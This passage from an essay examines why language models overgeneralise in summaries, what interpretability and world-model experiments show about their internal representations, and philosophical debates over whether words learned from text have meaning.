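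In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) looked at how models rate such statements. They showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, wording each as a bare general statement, in the past tense, or with a hedge. Laypeople thought the general statements applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. If models associate this style with strong evidence, they might use it to make a summary sound authoritative. That is a guess, because how a model rates a sentence may have nothing to do with why it wrote a similar one in a summary.

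Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models overgeneralise because they are trained to please people. People who rate a chatbot's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and post-training would then reward a model for leaving out qualifications. This would explain why ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5, although both learned from a great deal of human writing. As further support, they cite ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, which overgeneralised less than some other new models. I don't find this evidence convincing, since companies normally put a model through post-training before they release even a preview. Nobody has tested the explanation directly.

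None of the three explains why the odds of a general conclusion almost doubled when the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and wrote fewer general conclusions with that prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they didn't test this explanation either.

Researchers could separate these causes by varying the item about the nurses:

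- **Careless reading:** Put the sentence about younger patients in the middle of a fifty-page report. If the model mainly overlooks things, it should drop the limit more often there than in the short version.
- **Familiar phrasing:** Write a matching item in which doctors teach nurses. A model that drifts towards the usual arrangement should reverse the roles in the original item but not in this one.
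- **Training to please:** Compare the same model before and after post-training. If the limit disappears from the summaries only afterwards, post-training is probably responsible.

People should summarise the same texts, some of them in a hurry, so that there is a baseline for each kind of error.

It would also help to ask the model afterwards whether the training made a difference for younger patients. If the answer is no, but the summary left out the limit, the model could find the limit and the problem was in the reporting. This still wouldn't show that the model had taken the limit into account while writing, because the question mentions younger patients and so points to the limit. To test that, researchers would have to examine what the model represented about the patients as it wrote the summary.

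## Do models represent what a text is about?

A model that summarises the item about the nurses might represent who taught whom, or it might only track which words usually appear near "taught". To count as a representation of the situation, something in the model's internal activity would have to meet three conditions:

1. It varies with the situation. "Nurses taught doctors" and "Doctors taught nurses" contain the same words, so it has to differ between them.
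2. It stays the same when only the wording changes. "Doctors learned from nurses" describes the first situation with the names in the order of the second.
3. The model uses it to produce the output. If researchers alter it so that the doctors do the teaching, the summary should change to match.

The first condition is easy to meet by itself, because almost any change to a text changes a model's vectors. The second requires only that some part of the model's activity doesn't depend on the wording, even if other parts do. Establishing the third requires an intervention, because a probe alone isn't enough.

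Testing this on news articles is hard, partly because nobody can list everything that is true in the situation an article describes. Some researchers therefore use board games, where the situation is the position on the board, which a short program can work out exactly.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players moved, so to know which moves are legal, a reader has to work out the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times.

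Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and it was given neither the rules nor the layout of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it was recalling games from training, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began on square C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on games it had not seen was only 0.02%.

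The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong at its best, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the model got about 26% wrong. So most of the information came from the model's training, not the probe.

The researchers altered the model's activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, without changing the list of moves. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity unchanged. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have learned what usually follows them.

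Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. Linear probes had failed because they were trained to tell black discs from white, whereas the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for that distinction classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer. Adding a single vector to the activity in each layer changed which player owned a disc in the model's representation, and the model's predictions changed accordingly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that they all learn the layout of the board.

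The model doesn't predict moves from the board alone, though. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right before the layer where the full board became readable. Near the end, most of the few empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could be enough. Altering the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and a simpler rule.

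### Texas, and the opposite of "small"

An Othello board is also much simpler than what an article describes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that planned "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found two circuits that handle something closer to ordinary language.

In the first example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, though the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The word "capital" activates features that promote the name of a capital, and together with the Texas features, these promote "Austin".

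When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas".

The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, as one would expect if the two names often appeared together in the model's training data. One could fairly describe the longer route as a series of associations too, first between Dallas and Texas and then between Texas, "capital" and Austin. But unlike a table of which words occur together, this route has a middle step that researchers can replace, and the rest of the circuit then uses the replacement correctly.

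The second circuit bears on the condition about wording, because a translation changes nearly every word and keeps the sense. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the same request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers could also change each part of the request separately:

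- When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- When they replaced the features for the size of something small with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- When they replaced the features that identify the language, the answer changed language but kept its meaning.

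The synonym features had to be six times as active as in the original English prompt, which put the model in a state it would not normally reach. The shared features also promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones. But the sharing extends beyond opposites. Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations and found that the features overlapped most in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

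### Words that the model doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched newer Claude models for representations like the one for Texas, which the model could put into words but doesn't have to. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a model's activity would affect what it writes, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate

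$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector in that layer at position $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Without it, the lens would also pick up activity that happens to promote a word in one particular sentence. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce. Usually only a few dozen words stand out at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the model's activity the J-space.

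*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes experiments that replaced one concept inside a model with another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In prompts about France, the same internal replacement of "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. One change could not have altered all four answers if the model had stored France separately for each kind of question.

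Fluent writing may not depend on these representations. In another experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model must have had at least one other record of the language that the change did not affect.

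The researchers also removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller, intact model. Almost any serious damage would make a summary worse, but the survival of the other abilities suggests that summarising and rhyming need something beyond the processes that keep text fluent. For rhyme, this includes the planned word, which appears in the J-space at the start of the line.

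These experiments measure which words a model's activity makes it likely to produce, and whether changing that activity changes the model's answers. They don't show that Claude experiences anything. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the term "global workspace" from a theory of how information in the brain becomes available for speech and reasoning, but they take no position on whether a model with such a workspace has feelings. They also point out that a transformer lacks some features the theory describes in the brain, such as signals that loop back.

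The work has had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they questioned the team before publication and that the paper changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

The lens's main weakness here is that it produces only a list of single-token words. The words "nurse", "doctor" and "teach" could appear on the list whichever group did the teaching. A model may represent the roles in some other form, but these results don't show it. The Dallas circuit has a similar limit, because the model learned the location of Dallas in training, not from the prompt. Li and colleagues cite a more relevant earlier study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021), which found that when language models processed artificial texts describing a changing situation,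 their activity encoded its current state at least weakly.

### Good routes from a bad map

A model can predict well without representing the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses a column at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

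Vafa and colleagues therefore look beyond the next token. They test whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation, and whether it allows some continuations after only one of them when the situations differ. These tests correspond to the conditions about wording and about varying with the situation, and they don't require access to the model's internal activity.

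They applied the tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, which simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

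All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible, including routes between pairs of places it had not seen together. The table shows the results of the other tests.

| Training routes | Probe identifies the current intersection | Same continuations from the same situation | Continuations that distinguish different situations | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
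|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The third column is a strict measure, because when two routes lead to the same situation, a single difference between their continuations counts as a failure. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the map is wrong. But the researchers also drew the map that the third model's routes implied, and it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one.

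To test detours, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns. When they replaced just 1% of turns, the first model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only around a third of routes would include a detour at that rate. The model must have failed on most of those, although an accurate map would have let it find another way to the destination.

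The first two models also show why probe results need careful interpretation. A probe could identify the right intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time, yet the models got lost when they left the expected route.

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello models. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and played nearly perfect games even when its moves were changed, which supports the original claim about that model. The model trained on about 112,000 championship games did poorly and failed as soon as its moves were changed. It had far fewer games to learn from, so the strategic play in those games may not be the only reason. But people write with a purpose, so most writing is more like championship play than random play. This is a reason not to generalise from Othello-GPT's success to language models.

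The team also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Person A is sitting in seat 2" and "Person B is two seats away from Person C" allow the same arrangements, so the same further statements should be possible after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed all the seats, but it treated equivalent sets of statements alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so 53% of the time. All eight are now old, but a summariser needs a similar ability, because an article can also give the same information in different ways.

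### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later examined how well a model can apply its knowledge to a new task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be exact.

The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this is

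$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, and its other predictions were poor. With a larger set of solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and did not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

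The comparison is not quite even, because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly. The force on a light planet orbiting a heavy sun is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path hardly depends on that mass, so a model can infer little about the mass from the positions. Predicting an orbit doesn't require forces either. Kepler did it with ellipses decades before Newton, so a model could represent something real about orbits without representing gravity.

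Still, missing information about mass probably doesn't explain everything. The model tended to treat some orbits with very different masses, positions and velocities as similar, and some nearly identical ones as different. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

They found a milder version of this in Othello. They took a network that could already predict moves and trained it to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. This can be consistent with the earlier probe results. If a probe is right about 99.6% of squares and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time ($0.996^{64}$). A model can have a causally important representation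 of the board that is still wrong in places where the errors have little effect on its predictions.

### Are statistics and a model of the situation rivals?

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, argue that transformers rely mainly on which words occur together and therefore fail to form consistent representations of the things a text mentions. The taxi and seating experiments support their claim about inconsistency. But their explanation treats statistics and representation as alternatives, when a model can learn representations from statistics. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, and it learned to represent the board because the board makes the statistical patterns in those lists predictable.

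To explain how this can happen, Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that a language model learns much like an experimenter who varies one circumstance at a time and observes what changes. Across a large body of text, swapping the people on either side of "taught" changes what comes later, while replacing "taught" with "showed" often makes little difference. To predict well, a model has to be sensitive to the first kind of change but not the second, and these are the first two conditions for representing a situation.

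However, an experimenter chooses what to vary, while a training set contains only the variation its writers happened to produce. Pietsch himself stresses that the text must vary enough. The taxi models fit his account well. Shortest routes contain no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, and the models trained on them couldn't recover from one. The model trained on random routes, which include every kind of turn, handled detours much better.

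On this view, a model learns as much about a situation as it needs to predict its training text, and it may use a simpler method wherever one works. In news about surgery, the surgeon usually saves the patient, so representing who saved whom helps a model only with exceptions like the patient who saved her surgeon. A model could then use both association and a representation, as Claude does with Dallas, and get an unusual story wrong when the association is stronger.

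The claim that models track only which words go together is therefore false as a general claim, because it can't explain why changing a disc inside Othello-GPT changes the moves it predicts, or why substituting California produces "Sacramento". There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that the models in these experiments often rely on association or partial rules where a consistent representation would work better. We don't know how far this applies to the best current models, since the taxi and orbit models were small networks built for one task and the language models in the seating test date from 2024 or earlier.

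A model can use even a memorised association in different contexts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one of its features works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature was active when the model had to predict, in a list of scientific references, the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

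## Can words learned from text alone have meaning?

Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features for Texas and uses them to get from "Dallas" to "Austin". This leaves open whether "Austin" in its answer names a city or is only a string of letters that readers take for a name. Philosophers debated this question long before transformers existed, mostly through imaginary cases where someone uses words flawlessly without understanding them.

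### The Chinese room

The most famous of these cases is about reading a story. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short texts. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that a program like this literally understood the story.

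Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing of the story. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand the story either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks.

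According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rules, the notes and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that a separate Chinese subsystem in his head understands the story. Searle replies that their only reason for saying so is that the subsystem gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers prove understanding.

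Searle is right about that, but his own answer also assumes what it should prove, which is that if the man doesn't understand, no process he carries out in his head can understand either. The systems reply denies exactly this. Suppose a man works through a weather simulation by hand without knowing what the numbers stand for. One could say that they still represent a storm. Searle would say that they do so only to the people who interpret them. That is a serious position, but the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't establish it.

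Intuitions about the memorised program are also hard to trust. GPT-2 needs roughly 1.5 billion multiplications for each token, so a man who did one multiplication per second in his head would take nearly 48 years to produce one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's conclusion as covering all digital computers, now or in the future. He accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, but he held that running a program is never enough by itself. His argument therefore applies regardless of what a program has learned from. Later arguments are narrower and depend on what the program learned from.

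### Learning from a dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that depends on the people who read them. He imagines learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so every definition leads to more unknown symbols. This would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, but scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in much the same way, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language.

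His solution is to connect a basic set of words to the senses. A system would learn to pick out horses from what its sensors detect, and the word "horse" would name them. Once it had a word for stripes as well, it could learn "zebra" from a description.

Harnad criticised programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and he suggested using neural networks to recognise horses. A language model is a neural network, so part of his criticism doesn't apply to it. But a model that learns only from text has no sensors, so it still has the dictionary problem. It has far more text than a dictionary contains, but it can only relate words to other words.

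### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models, by which they mean systems whose only training is to predict strings. They call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and what people use them to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, so $M$ contains pairs such as the words "Open the window!" and the wish to have a particular window opened. To understand an expression is to get from the words to the intent. Expressions also have a standing meaning, which stays constant across contexts, and Bender and Koller hold that this too must connect words to something outside language. Their argument then runs as follows:

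1. Meaning relates linguistic forms to something outside language, above all to what speakers intend.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

They illustrate it with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

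As long as A only wants to chat about her day, the octopus might pass for B. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can't build one, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here. Until then, its messages seemed meaningful only because A interpreted them as B's.

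Searle allowed his man in the room to give perfect answers. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which makes their argument easier to test. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, one response was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had overheard only two people's small talk, whereas a language model is trained on what hikers write about bears, so this isn't a fair test of the octopus. But it does show that text can contain the practical knowledge that Bender and Koller treat as out of reach in their story.

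Bender and Koller also argue from how children learn. They cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and studies suggesting that children learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show that a different kind of learner, with far more text, must fail.

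Bender's later thought experiment puts the reader in the octopus's place. The forum post *An AI thought experiment by Emily Bender* (BootinUp, 2023) quotes the set-up. Someone who can't read Thai has unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, but has nobody to talk to and can't use books that contain illustrations or any writing that isn't Thai. Could this person learn to understand written Thai? *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* (Bjarnason, 2023) quotes Bender's verdict that the machine's only knowledge is "knowledge of distribution of linguistic form".

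The visitor has an advantage over a language model, because the visitor already knows a language. Researchers have built translation systems without a dictionary or translated sentences, by matching the patterns of relations among words in separate collections of text in two languages. A very patient visitor might work out in this way which Thai word corresponds to "rain". But the visitor would understand the word only because they already know what rain is, and a model has no earlier language to draw on.

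Bender and Koller write that if these translation systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation turned out not to require understanding. Accepting that it doesn't would avoid the contradiction, but translation could then no longer be used to test their conclusion.

### Meaning as a network of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that what a word refers to determines its meaning. "Justice" means something although nobody can point to it, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. A country could print its postage stamps on clear glass, make them larger than a house, or sell and track them entirely online. They would still be stamps because, roughly, people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered.

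Conceptual role theory holds that the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in how the concept relates to others, such as payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a model that has learned those relations has learned an important part of the meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill also reject the premise that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it. Human concepts shaped the text, so a learner can work back from the text to the concepts, much as people can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite one study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of human colour space, and another in which a few examples were enough to connect such a structure to what it represents. If that is right, the octopus might need to see only a few objects from the island to work out what many of its words refer to.

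But the comparison with gravity also shows how the process can fail, since Vafa and colleagues' network learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law.

Millière and Buckner add that conceptual role theory has traditionally required a thinker to draw the right inferences and combine concepts correctly, as well as know which concepts are similar. By that standard, GPT-4 had at best a patchy grasp of who was sitting where, since it treated equivalent seating clues differently. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the models' concepts are incomplete. They say the models lack, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words, which are close to what Bender and Koller call communicative intent.

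Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more radical objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Suppose a model uses "and" exactly as logic requires, treating "A and B" as true only when both parts are true. An electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, but those voltages aren't about anything. They conclude that "and" expresses a logical idea only if the sentences it joins already mean something.

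The comparison is an objection to the view that one small pattern is enough for meaning. But Piantadosi and Hill have in mind a network of many thousands of concepts, and nothing in an electrical panel corresponds to stamps, payment and delivery. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a separate argument that the model's other words are meaningless, and that argument is about intention.

Whatever their theory of meaning, researchers can examine how many of the relevant relations a model has learned. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Ellie Pavlick the view that studying the models' representations should settle the question, which thought experiments alone cannot do.

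### The history of a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but argue that reference is surprisingly easy to achieve. Ants that happen to leave a trail in the sand spelling "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" haven't said anything, but a logic student who texts the same sentence has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

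Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that mistakenly credited him with Gödel's work. When Luke uses the name "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be referring to Gödel. Similarly, people can use "elm" and "beech" correctly without being able to tell the trees apart.

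A model's training text comes from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the premise that this text contains only forms, because its words already have a history that connects them to things. The model doesn't need to know this history, since Luke doesn't know it either.

They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through text on a screen. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would think his words referred to the world outside. The example shows that a speaker may not need to have seen what he talks about. But readers may credit Izzy with meaning because he is a human being who presumably wants to get out, rather than because of where his words came from.

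Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they leave that question open. They also distinguish whether the word "Peano" refers to Peano from whether the model refers to him when it produces the word. Bender and Koller could accept that the word refers to Peano and still deny that the model is talking about anyone.

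Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a name's history isn't enough without an intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this account of names, as saying that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same person as whoever they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

They also describe a hypothetical community that writes exactly the same texts as English speakers but means something entirely different by them. A model trained on those texts would be identical to one trained on English, so they conclude that meaning makes no difference to what a model learns. But such a community is hard to imagine. If people used "nurse" for doctors and "doctor" for nurses, they would write different sentences about who performs operations, unless their hospitals were different too.

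A better example is Twin Earth, which Mandelkern and Linzen take from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It is an imaginary planet whose rivers and lakes contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth could have written the same texts while their words for water referred to different liquids. Text alone therefore doesn't completely determine what words refer to. But people's beliefs about the two liquids would also have matched, so this problem isn't unique to language models.

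### What a speaker intends

Bender and Koller's argument is hardest to answer where it concerns intention. Knowing how "Peano" relates to other concepts, or where the name comes from, doesn't reveal whether someone who says that Peano proved the theorem is making a mistake, telling a joke or setting a trap for a student.

Piantadosi and Hill distinguish two kinds of intention. Semantic intention means that the words come from an internal representation of what they are supposed to mean, and pragmatic intention means that the speaker wants to achieve something by saying them. In 2022 they thought that large models probably do some implicit planning as they write. The experiments with couplets have since confirmed that some models do, but those plans were for a rhyme, not for an effect on a listener.

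Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous sentences. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses. In their view, the speaker's intention determines which meaning the sentence has, so if a model has no intentions, its sentence has neither. They extend this argument to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else, and a speaker has to use it as a word of a particular language.

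They require only an implicit intention, not a deliberate thought about meaning. They describe this intention as a link from an internal representation to what the speaker says. But they deny that models have even such a link, partly because, they say, a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the equipment. That is true only of the vector that enters the first layer, before attention adds information from the surrounding words.

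The Dallas experiment is evidence against their further claim that a model has no memories of places to consult, since the model's answer depended on its features for Texas. By their own definition, an internal cause of this kind looks rather like an implicit intention. They could still reply that these features aren't about Texas, because the vectors have no fixed interpretation. That is an objection about reference, to which Mandelkern and Linzen offer an answer but not a proof.

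A person who mentions the bat in the window usually wants somebody to know about it. Even if one accepts Mandelkern and Linzen's answer, it doesn't show that a model can intend to inform anyone. They don't think a speaker needs explicit thoughts about language, and they warn against holding a model to a higher standard than a child. But they leave open whether a model can intend to use words as its community does, and intending to inform someone is a further step.

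Whether a model's words have meaning is a separate question from whether the model has conscious experience. A newborn baby presumably feels things before it knows any words, and people can talk about ultraviolet light without ever having seen it. Searle's thought experiment makes the two questions easy to confuse because readers imagine what it would be like to be the man in the room. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that understanding language doesn't require consciousness. A philosopher could disagree, for example by claiming that only a conscious being can intend anything, but would have to argue for that claim separately.

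### Images, programs and ratings

The octopus argument, as Bender and Koller stated it, does not apply to many current chatbots, because they learn from more than text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs, from records of whether a conversation succeeded, or from pairs of texts labelled to show how they are related.

Bender and Koller define the meaning of a computer program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and argue that a model can't learn this from the written code alone. Developers now also train models by having them write programs, running those programs, and rewarding the ones that pass a set of tests. This gives the model the missing information about what programs do, so by Bender and Koller's definition it could learn what code means.

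The same is true of ordinary language, to a lesser degree. Pictures connect the word "coconut" to what coconuts look like, and human ratings give some information about what people wanted when they asked a question. But Bender and Koller add that a system can learn meaning from such data only to the extent that the data represent what people intend. A photograph of a funeral doesn't show what a mourner wanted to tell the dead, and a rating of two condolence letters shows which one somebody preferred but not why.

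Harnad would add that an image alone has no more meaning than a picture inside a camera, so a system also has to learn which features make something a horse. For Searle, neither images nor ratings would help, because the program would receive them as more symbols, like those given to the man in the Chinese room.

### The summary and the elegy

These arguments seem to matter less for a summary than for a poem about grief, because a summary only has to match an existing text. Someone who had never seen a drip could summarise the item about the nurses if they knew how the words relate to one another, which is what text teaches best. Summarising fiction takes more knowledge, because the summariser has to know what it means when the cold settles into a climber on a summit, but many readers have learned that from books too.

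A summary can also inherit its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which is meaningful because it preserves what Carson wrote. They deny that chatbot output in general gets meaning this way, since chatbots are not copiers. But a faithful summary is close to a copy, because it preserves some of what a particular journalist meant. A summary in which the doctors teach the nurses is more like a copy with so many mistakes that it has lost the original meaning.

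Even Bender and Koller are undecided about summarisers. They accept that a marker like "tl;dr" may be enough to produce a successful summariser. They write that one could say either that such a system finds summaries without understanding the text, or that the marker gives it information beyond pure form.

Suppose that a model writes a poem with the line "I set out two cups and put one back". Unlike a summary, the line has no source whose meaning it could preserve. Readers will understand that the second cup stands for someone who has died, and some will want to know who, but nobody died. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call the line's meaning "ersatz", because readers supply it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. This does many readers no harm, but a mourner who takes comfort in the thought that the writer has felt the same would be mistaken.

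The best objection is that this argument rests on judging the summary by whether it is correct but the poem by whether anyone means it. Much of the contrast disappears if both are judged the same way. The model doesn't intend to inform anyone with the summary either, and readers can check whether the poem makes sense, which it wouldn't if someone set out two cups and put back three. Poets also write in the voices of people who never existed, and nobody thinks those poems are defective because the speaker's grief is invented.

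The contrast lies in what readers want, which varies from one summary or poem to another, and the objection is right that it doesn't reveal two different processes in the model. Someone reading a limerick, for example, rarely cares who felt what. But poems with invented speakers still involve some intention, because a poet who makes up a mourner wants readers to notice something about grief.

The intention behind a model's words may come from the person who uses it. A widower might ask for twenty versions of a poem, keep the line about the cups because he had done what it describes that morning, and read it at the funeral. He would mean what he read, whether or not the model meant anything by it.

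## What would count as understanding a poem or an article?

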